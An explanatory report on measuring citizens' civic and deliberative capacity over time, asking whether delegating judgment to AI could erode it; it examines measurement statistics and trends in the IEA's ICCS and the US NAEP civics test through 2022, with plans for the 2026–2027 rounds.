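# Measuring civic and deliberative capacity across populations over time

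## What are civic and deliberative capacity, and what would count as erosion?

Civic capacity is the knowledge and skill a person needs to understand, judge and take part in public affairs. Deliberative capacity is the ability to give reasons, weigh opposing ones and revise a view in discussion with others. Governments and researchers have measured pieces of both for decades, using civics tests in schools, knowledge questions in surveys, moral reasoning questionnaires, scoring schemes for political speeches and expert ratings of whole countries. They built these instruments mainly to compare pupils, voters, debates and nations. As people begin to put political and moral questions to AI systems, the same instruments might also show whether populations are losing, keeping or gaining the ability to judge for themselves.

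Political theorists also apply the term "deliberative capacity" to institutions. Dryzek, in *Democratization as Deliberative Capacity Building*, asks how far a state's arrangements for public discussion are authentic, inclusive and consequential. An essay on the Blog of the APA, *Defending Democracy Through Deliberative Capacity Building* (2025), describes capacity as having structures that can host such discussion. A country could gain institutional capacity by opening ten citizens' assemblies in a decade, even if the people attending them became worse at weighing an argument over the same period.

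### A voter and a referendum

Suppose a voter's town will hold a referendum on borrowing 40 million euros for a tram line. Her knowledge includes who will repay the loan and whether the result binds the council. Her skill lets her notice that the "cost per household" in a campaign leaflet leaves out the interest. Her disposition is her willingness to spend an evening on the question and to be persuaded by a neighbour's good argument. Her behaviour is what she does, such as reading, arguing, voting or staying at home.

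People often have some of these four without the others. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, takes one of the distinctions from Aristotle, that a person may have moral skill without being virtuous, because she does not act on it reliably or acts well only for non-moral reasons. The voter with a sick child may skip the leaflet this year and read the next one without difficulty.

Erosion is a lasting fall in what people can do. Lower turnout is not erosion, nor is a poor score on a test that people had no reason to take seriously. A useful thought experiment is to imagine the voter with a good reason to try but without her phone, and ask whether she can still find the missing interest.

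### The delegation hypothesis and its rival

Delegation means letting another person or a system form a judgment one would otherwise have formed oneself. Voters have always done some of it, by following a party, a union or a well-informed friend. The worry about AI runs as follows:

1. The voter asks an AI system which way to vote, and no longer works through the leaflet.
2. She gets less practice, and skills that depend on practice weaken.
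3. Checking the system's advice takes much the same skill as forming the judgment, so she becomes less able to tell good advice from bad.
4. Errors then pass unnoticed, and nothing prompts her to start practising again.

Vallor, a philosopher, developed the argument using the case of soldiers who supervise autonomous weapons. She argues that even if the machines decide at least as well as people, someone fit to overrule a decision must have become expert in making that kind of decision through repeated practice and correction, and automation removes the opportunities to practice. She adds that people tend to trust a computer's judgment over their own.

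Brian Patrick Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, extends the point to AI in general. He draws a comparison with airlines that have pilots handle take-off and landing themselves so that they don't lose the hardest skills. The ethicist Charles Ess applies the same point to the virtues citizens need for democracy. Both offer predictions rather than measurements. Extending the argument from soldiers to voters is also a stretch, because most citizens never had professional training in political judgment to lose.

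*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies could gradually lose control of their economies, cultures and states as AI replaces the human labour and thought on which those systems depend. Two of the mechanisms it describes bear on capacity. First, people and firms may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over, so decline could begin before much delegation has happened. Second, government run with AI may grow too complex for citizens to understand or criticise. A test of fixed difficulty would not detect this second problem, because citizens' abilities would be unchanged while their task had become harder. The political indicators the paper suggests, such as the complexity of legislation, track this kind of problem but do not measure citizens' abilities.

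*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The narrower claim about skill does not need that assumption, because a voter can hand over her judgment to today's systems.

The rival hypothesis is that AI help leaves judgment unharmed or improves it. An assistant might explain the loan to a voter who would otherwise have guessed, or handle routine questions so that she can concentrate on hard ones. Vallor herself treats deskilling as an empirical question whose answer depends on the context of use, and notes that computers had seemed, up to the time she wrote, to increase skills as much as they reduced them. She suggests that AI could give soldiers better information about the moral features of a situation, or feedback on how they tend to make decisions. Green likewise imagines AI making people more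 discerning about facts.

If delegation erodes skill, people who delegate heavily should do worse over time when they work without help, even if their results with help hold steady or improve. If people learn from assistance, their unaided results should improve too. If assistance only frees their attention, they may do worse on the tasks they hand over and better on the ones they keep. Experiments could help distinguish these possibilities, as could panel studies that follow the same people for years.

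Even if unaided skill clearly declined, the cause would still be uncertain. In *Tools of war and virtue*, a reply to Vallor, Hovd looks for the source of ethical deskilling in the structure of institutions. Civic skill could similarly decline because a school system drops civics lessons or a town loses its newspaper.

### What a score can and cannot carry

*Validity* is the degree to which a score reflects what it claims to measure. Suppose a quiz has 15 questions on the names of office-holders and 5 on interpreting a ballot paper. One voter knows every name but cannot interpret the ballot, and scores 15. Another knows 4 names and gets all 5 ballot questions right, and scores 9. The quiz ranks the first voter higher, even though the second is better prepared to vote in the tram referendum.

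The *standard deviation* (SD) is the typical spread of individual scores, and we can use it to compare tests that have different units. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) began testing 15-year-olds in 2000 through its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). PISA's original scale had a mean of 500 and an SD of 100, so a fall of 15 points is 0.15 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of that size puts the average pupil where the 44th percentile used to be.

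*Reliability* is the degree to which a person would score about the same on another day or with another set of similar questions. Statisticians express it as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a standard deviation of 100 and a reliability of 0.84, one person's score is typically off by 40 points. That is too imprecise to detect a small decline in one person, but random errors largely cancel out in the average of thousands of scores.

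Averages have a *sampling error* because a survey reaches only some of the population. With an SD of 100, the average from a simple random sample of 400 people is typically off by 5 points, and the average from a sample of 2,500 is typically off by 2. The error in a change between two surveys is larger because both surveys contribute to it. With two samples of 2,500, it is about 2.8 points. School studies have somewhat larger errors for the same number of people, because they sample whole schools and pupils within a school resemble one another.

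Comparing years also requires a *common scale*. If 60 per cent of answers are right in one year and 70 per cent in a later one, pupils may have improved or the questions may have become easier. *Linking* is used to tell which. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the standard designs, two of which matter most for trends. In one, different groups take different tests that share a block of "anchor" questions. If both years' pupils get 60 per cent of the anchor questions right, the apparent gain came from easier questions in the rest of the later test. In the other, testers randomly split a single population between two versions, so any systematic difference in results must come from the versions.

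The anchor questions are a sample, and a different set can give a different trend. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* (Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2020) compared German pupils' reading results from 2000 and 2009 using two sets of anchor questions. Pupils improved by 0.28 units on the scale of question difficulty with one set of 24 questions, but by only 0.12 with another set of 11.

*Measurement invariance* means that equally able people score alike whatever their group or year. For example, voters in 2025 might be as capable as voters in 2005 but answer a question about newspaper editorials correctly 50 per cent of the time instead of 70, because they rarely see an editorial page. Five such questions in a ten-question test would lower the average score by one mark, even though voters were no less able.

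Even a sound trend doesn't show who has changed. An *age* effect comes from growing older, a *period* effect touches everyone at a given time, and a *cohort* effect is shared by people born in the same years. Suppose that in 2006 people aged 20 score 50 and people aged 40 score 60, and that in 2026 the figures are 45 and 55. Perhaps people gain 10 points between 20 and 40, and something after 2006 lowered everyone's score by 5. Or perhaps people gain only 5 points between those ages, there was no period effect, and each generation started 5 points below the one born 20 years earlier. Both explanations fit all four scores exactly, and the arithmetic alone can't distinguish them because birth year is survey year minus age. Delegation could produce a period effect if adults of all ages stop practising, or a cohort effect if young people who grow up with AI never start.

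### A fall that may have come from the computer

A *mode effect* is a change in scores caused by how people take a test or survey, such as on paper, by telephone or online. Germany's PISA results show how easily people can mistake it for a change in ability.

German pupils' average PISA science score fell from 524 points in 2012 to 509 in 2015, while the average across OECD countries fell by 8 points. A 15-point fall is large for a national average over three years, and it ended a run of improvement that German policymakers had credited to their school reforms. But PISA also moved from paper to computer in 2015.

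Robitzsch and colleagues checked whether the test mode affected scores using a 2014 field test in 39 German schools, where organisers had randomly assigned pupils to answer the same questions on paper (517 pupils) or computer (506). Random assignment made the two groups equal in ability on average, so any systematic gap had to come from the mode. The computer group did worse by 0.23 SD in science, 0.14 in mathematics and 0.13 in reading, although the reading gap could have been due to chance.

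The OECD had foreseen the problem. It pooled the field-test data from all countries, picked out questions that seemed equally hard on paper and on computer, and used them to link the 2015 results to earlier years. In the German sample, however, even these questions were harder on computer, by 0.17 SD in science. The reanalysis instead linked the earlier paper tests to the field test's paper group and the 2015 test to its computer group, and treated the two groups as equal. This put Germany's 2015 science score between 528 and 531, a rise of 4 to 7 points that chance could explain. Nine analyses that did not fully correct for the mode effect showed falls of between 10 and 21 points. PISA also changed its statistical scaling model in 2015, but that made little difference.

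The correction is open to doubt. The German field test was small, its main purpose in many countries was to try out procedures, and Robitzsch and colleagues concede that it may overstate the mode effect. They also warn against applying the same correction indefinitely. If taking the test on computers lowers scores by 15 points in the year of the switch but has no effect nine years later, because pupils have grown used to computers, a fixed 15-point correction would show progress that would not appear on a paper test. The change of mode may explain all of the German fall or only part of it, but in either case the published 15-point fall was well short of proof that ability had declined.

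### Three tests for every instrument

To reveal erosion caused by delegation, an instrument has to be sensitive enough, repeated often enough, and able to separate a person's own judgment from any help they received.

A study's sensitivity can be expressed as its *minimum detectable change*, the smallest true change it would probably detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detection at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, this is about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate. The published German science trend had a standard error of 5.6 points, which combines 4.0 from the sampling of pupils and 3.9 from the choice of questions (independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares). Its minimum detectable change is about 16 points, or 0.16 standard deviations (SD). If a quarter of the population delegates heavily and each of those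 people loses 0.2 SD, the national average drops by 5 points, which a study of that precision would probably miss.

Frequent measurement matters because a decline may have started before people had chatbots. Two readings, in 2015 and 2025, cannot show when a fall between them began. If three earlier rounds gave scores of 500, 498 and 496, a fourth score of 494 would continue the existing decline, while a score of 480 would need a new explanation.

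Separation is the hardest of the three. An *unaided score* records performance without AI or internet help, and an *aided score* records performance on comparable tasks with that help. People disagree about which score matters for a democracy, but a survey completed at home without supervision may record an unknown mixture of both. Suppose everyone answers unaided at first and the average is 60. Ten years later, unaided performance has dropped to 50, but a quarter of respondents now consult an assistant and score 90. The survey average is still 60 despite the 10-point drop in unaided performance.

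## What have international civics tests of students found since 1999?

The main international measure of young people's civic capacity is a series of school tests run by the International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), a cooperative of research institutes and government agencies. IEA tested 14-year-olds on civics in 1971 and again in 1999, in its Civic Education Study (CIVED). In 2009 it began the International Civic and Citizenship Education Study (ICCS), which it repeated in 2016 and 2022. Average ICCS scores rose from 2009 to 2016, then fell almost to their 2009 level in 2022.

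### From CIVED to ICCS

In 1999 researchers surveyed nearly 90,000 pupils in 28 countries, Schulz and Sibberns report in *IEA Civic Education Study Technical Report*. Every pupil answered the same 38 multiple-choice questions. A year later the IEA gave a 42-question test to 17- and 18-year-olds in 16 countries.

ICCS is broader than CIVED was, with more on participation and more questions that require reasoning, and it spreads its questions over several test booklets. Because of these changes, Schulz, Ainley and colleagues (2025), in *Education for Citizenship in Times of Global Challenge*, see only limited scope for comparing 1999 with 2009. ICCS has its own scale, which starts in 2009, so subtracting a CIVED score from an ICCS score would be meaningless. The comparable results come from three rounds of ICCS over 13 years.

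| Round | Education systems | Questions in the test | Of these, used again in 2022 | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVED 1999 | 28 | 38 | separate scale | paper |
| ICCS 2009 | 38 | 80 | 26 | paper |
| ICCS 2016 | 24 | 88 | 55 (including the 26) | paper |
| ICCS 2022 | 24 | 141 | – | computer in 18, paper in 6 |

### Who takes the test

ICCS tests pupils in their eighth year of school, who are usually about 14. If a country's eighth-year pupils are younger than 13.5 on average, it tests the ninth year instead. Norway also tests its ninth year, to match the ages in other Nordic countries.

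Each country plans to sample at least 150 schools. Organisers pick schools at random, giving larger schools a proportionally higher chance, and then pick whole classes at random within them. A school with eight eighth-year classes is four times as likely to be picked as a school with two classes of the same size, but each of its classes then has a one in eight chance of selection instead of one in two. Pupils in both schools therefore have the same chance of taking the test.

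In 2022, about 82,000 pupils at 3,400 schools in 22 countries and two German states took part in ICCS. Nearly all were too young to vote. ICCS can therefore show whether each generation reaches adulthood with more or less civic capacity than the last, but it would miss a decline among adults who had the skills at 14 and later stopped using them.

### What the pupils have to do

About 30 per cent of the 2022 questions tested knowledge, and 70 per cent required pupils to reason or apply what they knew. One pair of questions, on fake news, began by defining the term so that all pupils understood it the same way. In the knowledge question, pupils had to recognise an action that would help them check whether a news article was true. On average 75 per cent got it right, ranging from 58 per cent in Lithuania to 92 per cent in Sweden. In the reasoning question, they had to write down two ways fake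 news could damage democracy. Markers accepted six kinds of answer, such as a loss of trust in public institutions or politicians escaping responsibility for their actions. Two thirds of pupils gave at least one acceptable answer, but only 21 per cent gave two different ones.

Another group of questions came closer to measuring deliberative capacity. Pupils read about a sports club with 80 members that wanted to vote through an app. They had to give one reason for and one reason against a rule that a vote should count only if at least 50 members took part. About 41 per cent gave a good reason for the rule and 29 per cent gave one against it. These questions were new in 2022 and were given only on computer, so there are no earlier results to compare. No ICCS question requires an extended argument or a reply to another person's objection.

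The test also has to make sense in every participating country. Fraillon, Schulz and Ainley explain that an international test cannot include questions about the details of one nation's institutions or about local civic issues. A pupil could therefore do well on ICCS without knowing, for example, what her town council is allowed to borrow.

### How answers become a score

Test designers divide the 141 questions into clusters and give each pupil a booklet containing only three clusters, so no pupil answers every question. In the 2009 design, whose main features later rounds kept, each cluster came first in one booklet, second in another and third in another, so that tiredness at the end of the test did not make some clusters look harder than they were.

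To compare pupils who took different booklets, analysts use the Rasch model, which gives the probability that a pupil answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. If a pupil's ability equals the question's difficulty, her chance of answering correctly is 50 per cent. If her ability is one unit higher, it is 73 per cent, and if it is one unit lower, it is 27 per cent. Because the chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, the analysts can estimate a pupil's ability from whichever questions she was given, as long as the booklets share enough clusters to put all the difficulties on one scale.

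They then converted the scores to a scale on which the 2009 average was 500 and the standard deviation was 100, weighting each country equally. To describe what scores mean, they put the questions in order of difficulty, looked for what questions of similar difficulty had in common, and shifted the boundaries between levels until each level had a distinct character. The current levels are 84 points wide. Pupils at Level D (311 to 394) recognise concrete examples of basic democratic features, such as equality before the law. Level C covers 395 to 478, and Level B covers 479 to 562. Pupils at Level A (563 and above) can judge a policy and justify a position. Giving one way fake news harms democracy has a difficulty of 488 (Level B), and giving two has a difficulty of 690 (Level A).

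### Up 17 points, then down 13

In *ICCS 2022 International Report & Results*, Schulz reported for IEA that average scores rose by 17 points between 2009 and 2016, fell by 13 between 2016 and 2022, and rose by 2 between 2009 and 2022. The first two changes add up to 4 rather than 2 because each figure covers only the countries with results for both of its years. Cyprus, Poland, Slovakia and Spain took part in 2009 and 2022 but not in 2016, so they can be included only in the 2009 to 2022 comparison.

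Thirteen countries have comparable results for 2016 and 2022. Average scores fell by a statistically significant amount in six of them and did not change significantly in the other seven. IEA contrasted this with 2009 to 2016, when some countries' scores rose and none fell. Eleven countries have results for 2009, 2016 and 2022. Eight of them improved significantly between 2009 and 2016, and five of those eight then declined significantly by 2022.

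The drop after 2016 occurred at more than one level of achievement. Across the 13 countries, the share of pupils at Level B or above fell from 70 to 64 per cent, while the share below Level D rose from 9 to 13 per cent. A 13-point change in test score is 0.13 SD, half of girls' 26-point lead over boys in 2022.

Scores may still have fallen in the seven countries without a significant change. The 2022 samples averaged about 3,400 pupils per education system, or 24 per school. A simple random sample of that size would have a standard error of 1.7 points. But classmates tend to have similar scores, and if a fifth of the variation in scores lay between classes, the standard error would be about 4 points. The standard error of a change between two such samples would be nearly 6 points, before adding any error from linking the tests. On these rough assumptions, a country's average would have to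 move by at least 11 points to count as significant, and a real fall of 8 points would usually be reported as "no change".

The average over 13 countries is much more precise because their sampling errors partly cancel out. On the same assumptions, sampling would add an error of only 1.6 points. Linking errors don't cancel, because every country relies on the same carried-over questions, and an unlucky choice of questions would push all the results in one direction. If the ICCS link were about as uncertain as the one behind the German PISA science trend, which added an error of 3.9 points on a similar scale, the combined error would be a little over 4 points, about a third of the 13-point fall. So the average decline is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

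### Where the story starts

Whether civic knowledge in Europe appears to have declined by 2022 depends on which earlier year it is compared with. Scores were lower than in 2016 but about the same as in 2009.

If we set the 2009 average at 500 and apply the two later changes in turn, the average is 517 in 2016 and 504 in 2022. If 2009 was normal, 2016 was an unusually good year and pupils have since returned to the usual level. But if the rise up to 2016 was a lasting improvement that should have continued at the same pace, pupils should have reached about 532 in 2022. They fell 28 points short of that, more than twice the published fall. We cannot tell from three readings which interpretation is right. With only one reading after the peak, we also cannot tell whether the loss will last, as erosion would.

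All ICCS pupils are about the same age, which rules out an age effect but leaves no way to tell a period effect from a cohort effect.

### Did the pandemic cause the fall?

Schulz asked whether the pandemic was a cause. He suggested that civics might have suffered more than other subjects because schools gave it less attention in a crisis. The timing fits, since pupils sat the test between February and September 2022, after two years of disrupted schooling. Chatbots cannot have been a cause, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November.

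If the pandemic caused the decline, scores should have held up until early 2020 and then dropped. ICCS collected no data between 2016 and 2022, so a decline that began in 2017 would look the same. The national civics test in the United States has results from 2018, which leave a shorter gap. Countries that kept schools closed for longer should also have lost more. Scores fell in six countries and did not fall in seven, but this split is poor evidence on this point because all 13 went through the pandemic and the national estimates are too imprecise to sort them reliably. A better test would compare the size of each country's change with the number of weeks its schools were closed.

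Changes in news habits may have affected test scores, but they don't offer a simple explanation for both the rise between 2009 and 2016 and the fall between 2016 and 2022. The share of pupils who said they got information from television news fell from 66 per cent in 2016 to 50 per cent in 2022, which could have reduced civic knowledge. But newspaper reading had already dropped from 41 to 25 per cent between 2009 and 2016, while scores were rising.

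The pandemic might also have affected the results without affecting pupils' abilities. Schulz and colleagues describe great difficulty in persuading schools to take part in 2022. If schools with weaker pupils refused more often than usual, the published decline is too small, and if they refused less often, it is too large. IEA's minimum participation rates limit this problem but cannot remove it. The pandemic is still a reasonable explanation for the decline, but nobody can confirm it from the ICCS averages alone.

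### How far the trend can be trusted

The countries taking part change from round to round. There were 38 in 2009, while the 2022 round had 24 participants, 21 of them European. Some of those that dropped out were in Latin America and East Asia. A simple average of all participants would be useless as a trend, so IEA compares results only for the same countries, and only where their samples met its participation requirements each time. Denmark is excluded from the comparison between 2016 and 2022 because too few of its sampled schools and pupils took part in 2022. These restrictions make the trend more reliable, but it covers only a small, mostly European group.

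Comparisons between years depend on the questions carried over from earlier tests. The 2022 test had 55 from 2016, and 26 of those went back to 2009. That is more than either set of linking questions in the German PISA reading comparison, so the ICCS trend should depend less on which questions were chosen. The 2022 test also had a smaller share of questions on civic institutions than before and a larger share on civic principles and participation, partly because IEA wanted more about sustainable development and global citizenship. Analysts checked the new topics and concluded that they belonged on the same scale. Even so, students who knew less about parliaments but more about the climate than an earlier group might get the same total score.

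Switching from paper to computer could have caused a false decline, as may have happened in Germany's PISA results. To check, 11 countries that had moved to computers also gave the paper version to an extra sample of about 1,500 pupils each. The paper groups generally did slightly worse than the computer groups, so the switch would have tended to raise scores and cannot easily explain a fall. Analysts used the 2022 paper results to link back to 2016, and adjusted the scores of countries still using paper by less than 5 points. They based this adjustment on the average effect across the 11 countries. Because the effect varied between countries, individual countries' trends are less certain than the overall trend.

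Schulz, Ainley and colleagues published a revised version of their *ICCS 2022 International Report* (2023) in February 2024, with a list of incorrect data from the first version, so the figures for a particular country may depend on the edition.

### The Taiwanese study of internet access

Measuring a trend also requires measurement invariance, which the spread of the internet since 2009 may have weakened. In *Influences of internet access on civic knowledge measurement in Taiwan*, Chen, Tang and Jin (2024) looked for such effects in the 2016 test by comparing how 3,605 Taiwanese pupils with an internet connection at home and 333 without one answered 79 multiple-choice questions.

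Pupils with internet at home knew more overall, so the researchers looked for questions where the difference was unusually large or small. On a question about the social responsibilities of companies, 63 per cent of pupils with internet answered correctly, compared with 49 per cent of those without. The odds of a right answer were 1.7 times as high for pupils with internet, compared with about 1.2 times on a typical question. Of the six questions that stood out, five favoured pupils with internet at home and one, about art as political expression, favoured those without.

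Even those six may overstate the problem. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about four of the 79 questions would be flagged by chance even if none were biased. A second method flagged five questions, only three of them among the six, and a third flagged 22. Chen and colleagues also found that social background, or how often pupils talked with their parents about events abroad, might explain why four of the six were flagged, rather than the internet connection itself.

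The comparison covered pupils who took the test in the same year, so it cannot show whether any questions worked differently in 2022 than in 2009. The same technique could be used to check this by comparing pupils by test year instead of by internet connection. The comparison also concerned internet access at home, not what pupils could look up during the test. Pupils take ICCS at school, so their scores should be much closer to unaided performance than answers to a survey that people fill in alone at home.

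### ICCS 2027

The next round has new leadership. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) ran the 2022 round together with LUMSA University in Rome. The study centre is now at the University of Bath, in England. University of Bath's *The International Civic and Citizenship Education Study (ICCS)* gives the following timetable:

- **January to March 2026:** field trial of the new test
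- **February to April 2027:** main test in the Northern Hemisphere
- **September to November 2027:** main test in the Southern Hemisphere
- **December 2028:** international report
- **February 2029:** public database, with the technical report to follow in April

IEA's *ICCS 2027* gives slightly different dates for the northern-hemisphere test, March to May 2027. Bath lists 29 countries, including 19 of the 22 from the last round (all but Brazil, Colombia and Slovakia) and ten of the 11 that have taken part in every round. Those ten should then have four comparable results over 18 years.

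Students in every country will take the test on computer, in scenarios modelled on the digital settings where young people now find information. IEA promises to report trends for returning countries, but the published plans do not specify how many old questions the test will keep, or whether countries that used paper in 2022 will run both versions side by side when they switch. Without such a comparison, a change in those countries' scores would be hard to interpret.

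A new module for Grade 11 pupils, who are close to voting age, will run in 12 countries. Bath's description mentions questionnaires about attitudes and engagement but no test of knowledge, so the module seems unlikely to fill the gap IEA has left since it tested older pupils in 2000.

Neither organisation's description mentions AI. ACER lists digital technologies among the themes under consideration, along with climate change, armed conflict and human rights. The full framework, which IEA will release in 2027, may contain more. Questions about AI would help researchers learn what pupils know about it, but they would need the carried-over questions to detect a change in civic capacity.

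The 2022 results give a baseline from just before chatbots came into wide use, and the 2027 results will be the first since then. It will be difficult to separate the effects of chatbots on the 2027 results from those of the pandemic, because most pupils who take that test were about seven when the pandemic closed their schools, and many will have had access to a chatbot since the age of nine or ten.

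## What does the United States' national civics test show?

The United States measures pupils' civic knowledge through the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey whose results are published as the Nation's Report Card. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the Department of Education, runs the tests. The National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB), which is independent of the department, decides what they cover and when they take place. NCES gave the current civics test to eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14, six times between 1998 and 2022. The average score rose by about 4 points between 1998 and 2014, then fell back to its 1998 level by 2022.

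### What pupils answer

Pupils answer both multiple-choice and written questions. The Nation's Report Card's *Explore Results for the 2022 NAEP Civics Assessment* lists the subjects as democratic citizenship, government and American constitutional democracy. In *The National Civics Test Is Getting an Update* (Sparks, 2026), teacher Jen Reidel describes questions in which pupils apply legal and constitutional guarantees to a historical or present-day case. Pupils work alone, so the test covers civic capacity but very little of deliberative capacity. They take it at school, so scores should be close to unaided performance, as in the international test.

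About 7,800 pupils at 410 schools took the 2022 test, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Latest national test results underscore declining knowledge of U.S. history and civics*. Each answered only some of the questions because the full set would take too much school time. NCES needs 1,500 to 2,000 pupils to answer each question to estimate its difficulty reliably. If each pupil answers a quarter of the questions, every question gets about 1,950 answers. Analysts then put all pupils on one scale, as in the international test. Each pupil answers too few questions to be judged individually, so NAEP gives no scores for individuals or schools.

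### The scale and the achievement levels

The NAEP civics scale runs from 0 to 300. The Nation's Report Card page *About the NAEP Civics Assessment* explains that NCES set the 1998 average at 150 and the standard deviation at 35. A difference of 3.5 points is therefore a tenth of a standard deviation. Each grade has its own scale, so a fourth-grader's score can't be compared with an eighth-grader's.

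NAEP also sorts pupils into achievement levels. *Basic* means partial mastery of the knowledge and skills needed for proficient work, *Proficient* means competence with challenging material, and *Advanced* means superior performance. NCES says the levels are still used on a trial basis and asks readers to interpret them with caution.

People often misread the test's achievement levels. *Improving U.S. History and Civics Education for Students Begins with the States* (Snow and Infante-Green, 2026) says that only one in five eighth-graders showed essential knowledge in civics. That is roughly the share who reached Proficient (22 per cent), a demanding standard. In 2022, 69 per cent reached the lower level, Basic.

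### Six averages in 24 years

These are the eighth-grade results in NCES's *Average National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) civics scale score*, with standard errors in brackets:

| Year | Average | SD | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile | Below Basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 150 (0.7) | 35 | 103 | 153 | 192 | 30% |
| 2006 | 150 (0.8) | 35 | 102 | 154 | 191 | 30% |
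| 2010 | 151 (0.8) | 34 | 106 | 155 | 191 | 28% |
| 2014 | 154 (1.1) | 33 | 110 | 157 | 193 | 26% |
| 2018 | 153 (0.9) | 34 | 107 | 156 | 193 | 27% |
| 2022 | 150 (0.6) | 34 | 104 | 153 | 192 | 31% |

NCES reports that the average score fell by 2 points between 2018 and 2022. The rounded averages differ by 3 points, but NCES subtracts before rounding. For example, averages of 152.6 and 150.3 would round to 153 and 150 but differ by only 2.3. A fall of 2 points is 0.06 SD, about half the size of the international fall between 2016 and 2022. The average pupil in 2022 scored at the 48th percentile of pupils in 2018.

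The two standard errors combine to 1.1 points. A change must be about twice that size to be statistically significant, so the 2022 fall only just qualified. The true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 4 points.

This was the first decline for eighth grade, though several news reports described it as the first in the test's history. Twelfth-graders' average had already fallen from 151 to 148 between 2006 and 2010, with a combined standard error of 1.2. NCES has not given that grade a civics test since.

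The Nation's Report Card's *Average Scores* shows that scores fell significantly at the 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles but not at the 75th or 90th. In the rounded figures, the 10th percentile dropped by 3 points and the 90th by 1, but the standard error of the difference between those drops is about 2 points. The weakest pupils may therefore have lost more than the strongest, or everyone may have lost about the same.

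NCES found no significant difference between 1998 and 2022 in the average score or at any of the five percentiles it reports, though a true change of a point or so could easily have gone undetected. The average fell by about 4 points, or 0.12 SD, from its 2014 peak to 2022, which is more than three times the standard error of that change.

That longer comparison spans the civics test's move from paper to tablets in 2018. NCES links the two modes and adds an error term when it compares scores across them. The links between NAEP rounds are otherwise strong. Donoghue and Xu report in *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading* that a NAEP test typically shares 70 to 80 per cent of its questions with the one before, about twice the share in the 2022 international test.

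### A flat average in a changing population

The national average was 150 in both 1998 and 2022, but Hispanic pupils' average rose by 14 points, or 0.4 SD, over that period. White pupils' average did not change significantly, and the Nation's Report Card's *Student Group Scores and Score Gaps* reports that the gap between white and Hispanic pupils narrowed from 31 points to 19. Black pupils' average rose from 131 to 134.

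This can happen when groups with lower averages make up a growing share of pupils. Suppose 80 per cent of pupils are in a group that averages 158 and 20 per cent are in one that averages 127, so the overall average is 151.8. Later the split is 60 to 40 and the groups average 159 and 140. Both groups have improved, but the overall average has fallen to 151.4.

The flat line from 1998 to 2022 therefore hides a large improvement. But changes in the mix of pupils are a poor explanation for the fall after 2018. The averages for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander pupils all fell between 2018 and 2022, although none of those changes was significant on its own.

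### Why did scores fall in 2022?

NAEP is a repeated cross-section, so each round tests a new sample of eighth-graders. It can show that eighth-graders in 2022 scored lower than those in 2018, but it doesn't track how either group developed. NCES also warns that the survey is not designed to identify causes.

**Pandemic schooling.** The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. students' declining test scores in history and civics* (2023) presented the results as evidence of the pandemic's impact. Pupils took the test between January and March 2022, the same year as the international test, and both tests came before ChatGPT. A governing board member quoted by the Piedmont Exedra warned against blaming the pandemic alone, because scores in American history had fallen by a similar amount between 2014 and 2018.

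The civics results are less clear. The average fell by 1 point between 2014 and 2018, with a standard error of 1.4, and by another 2 points by 2022, with a standard error of 1.1. Scores may have held steady until schools closed and then dropped, or they may have been declining slowly since 2014, with the pandemic adding little. The 2022 sample was too small for state results, so researchers can't compare states by how long they closed their schools.

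**Less teaching time.** The National Council for the Social Studies (NCSS, 2023) pointed to cuts schools had made years earlier to courses, funding and teaching time. Donna Phillips of the Center for Civic Education told Sparks (2026), in *The Only National Civics Test Dates Back Decades*, that scores had been trending downward for two decades. She blamed No Child Left Behind, a 2002 federal law that pressed schools to raise reading and maths results.

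Her timing does not match the scores. Eighth-graders' average rose from 150 in 2006 to 154 in 2014, and fourth-graders' rose from 150 in 1998 to 157 in 2010. Schools may well have taught less civics in those years, but any loss did not show up in these averages at the time. In 2022, 49 per cent of eighth-graders said they were taking a class mainly about civics, according to The Nation's Report Card's *NAEP Report Card*. To test the explanation, researchers would need to know whether that share had fallen since 2018, and whether scores fell most where it had.

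Weaker reading may lower civics scores, because a pupil who struggles with a passage about the separation of powers may get the question wrong even if she understands the idea. RealClearEducation's *The Nation's Report Card Delivers a Split Verdict* (2026) cites research that dates a general decline in American test scores to 2013, which would fit a civics peak in 2014. NAEP's current software can read civics questions aloud, which helps pupils who have trouble decoding words but not those who have trouble following an argument.

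These explanations could all be true, and NAEP's averages cannot show how much each contributed to the 2-point fall. Scores also fell internationally, which is a reason to doubt that a purely American cause, such as a federal school law, accounts for all of the decline.

### The 2026 test

NCES gave the next civics test between 26 January and 20 March 2026. *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card* (Soldner and Muldoon, 2026) and NAGB's *Assessment Schedule* (2026) both give summer 2027 as the scheduled release date for the results.

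This will be the first measurement of American pupils' civic knowledge since chatbots came into wide use. Most of the pupils who took the test were in second grade when the pandemic closed their schools and in fifth grade when ChatGPT appeared. As with the international test of 2027, it will be hard to separate the effects of the pandemic from those of chatbots.

If the 2026 average is as precise as the 2022 one, the minimum detectable change between them will be about 2.4 points, or 0.07 SD, which is small for a survey of this kind. But the loss imagined earlier, 0.2 SD for a quarter of the population, would lower the average by only 1.7 points, so NAEP would have about an even chance of detecting it.

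In 2026, NCES also began using schools' own devices for the NAEP reading and maths tests where those devices are good enough, instead of bringing its own computers to every school. Comparing schools that use their own devices with schools that use NCES's computers would mix the effect of the device with other differences between the schools. NCES therefore planned a bridge study, a comparison that links old and new conditions. Under NCES's *NAEP 2026 Part A v37* (2025), some schools with suitable devices still use NCES's computers, so that NCES can compare similar schools on both.

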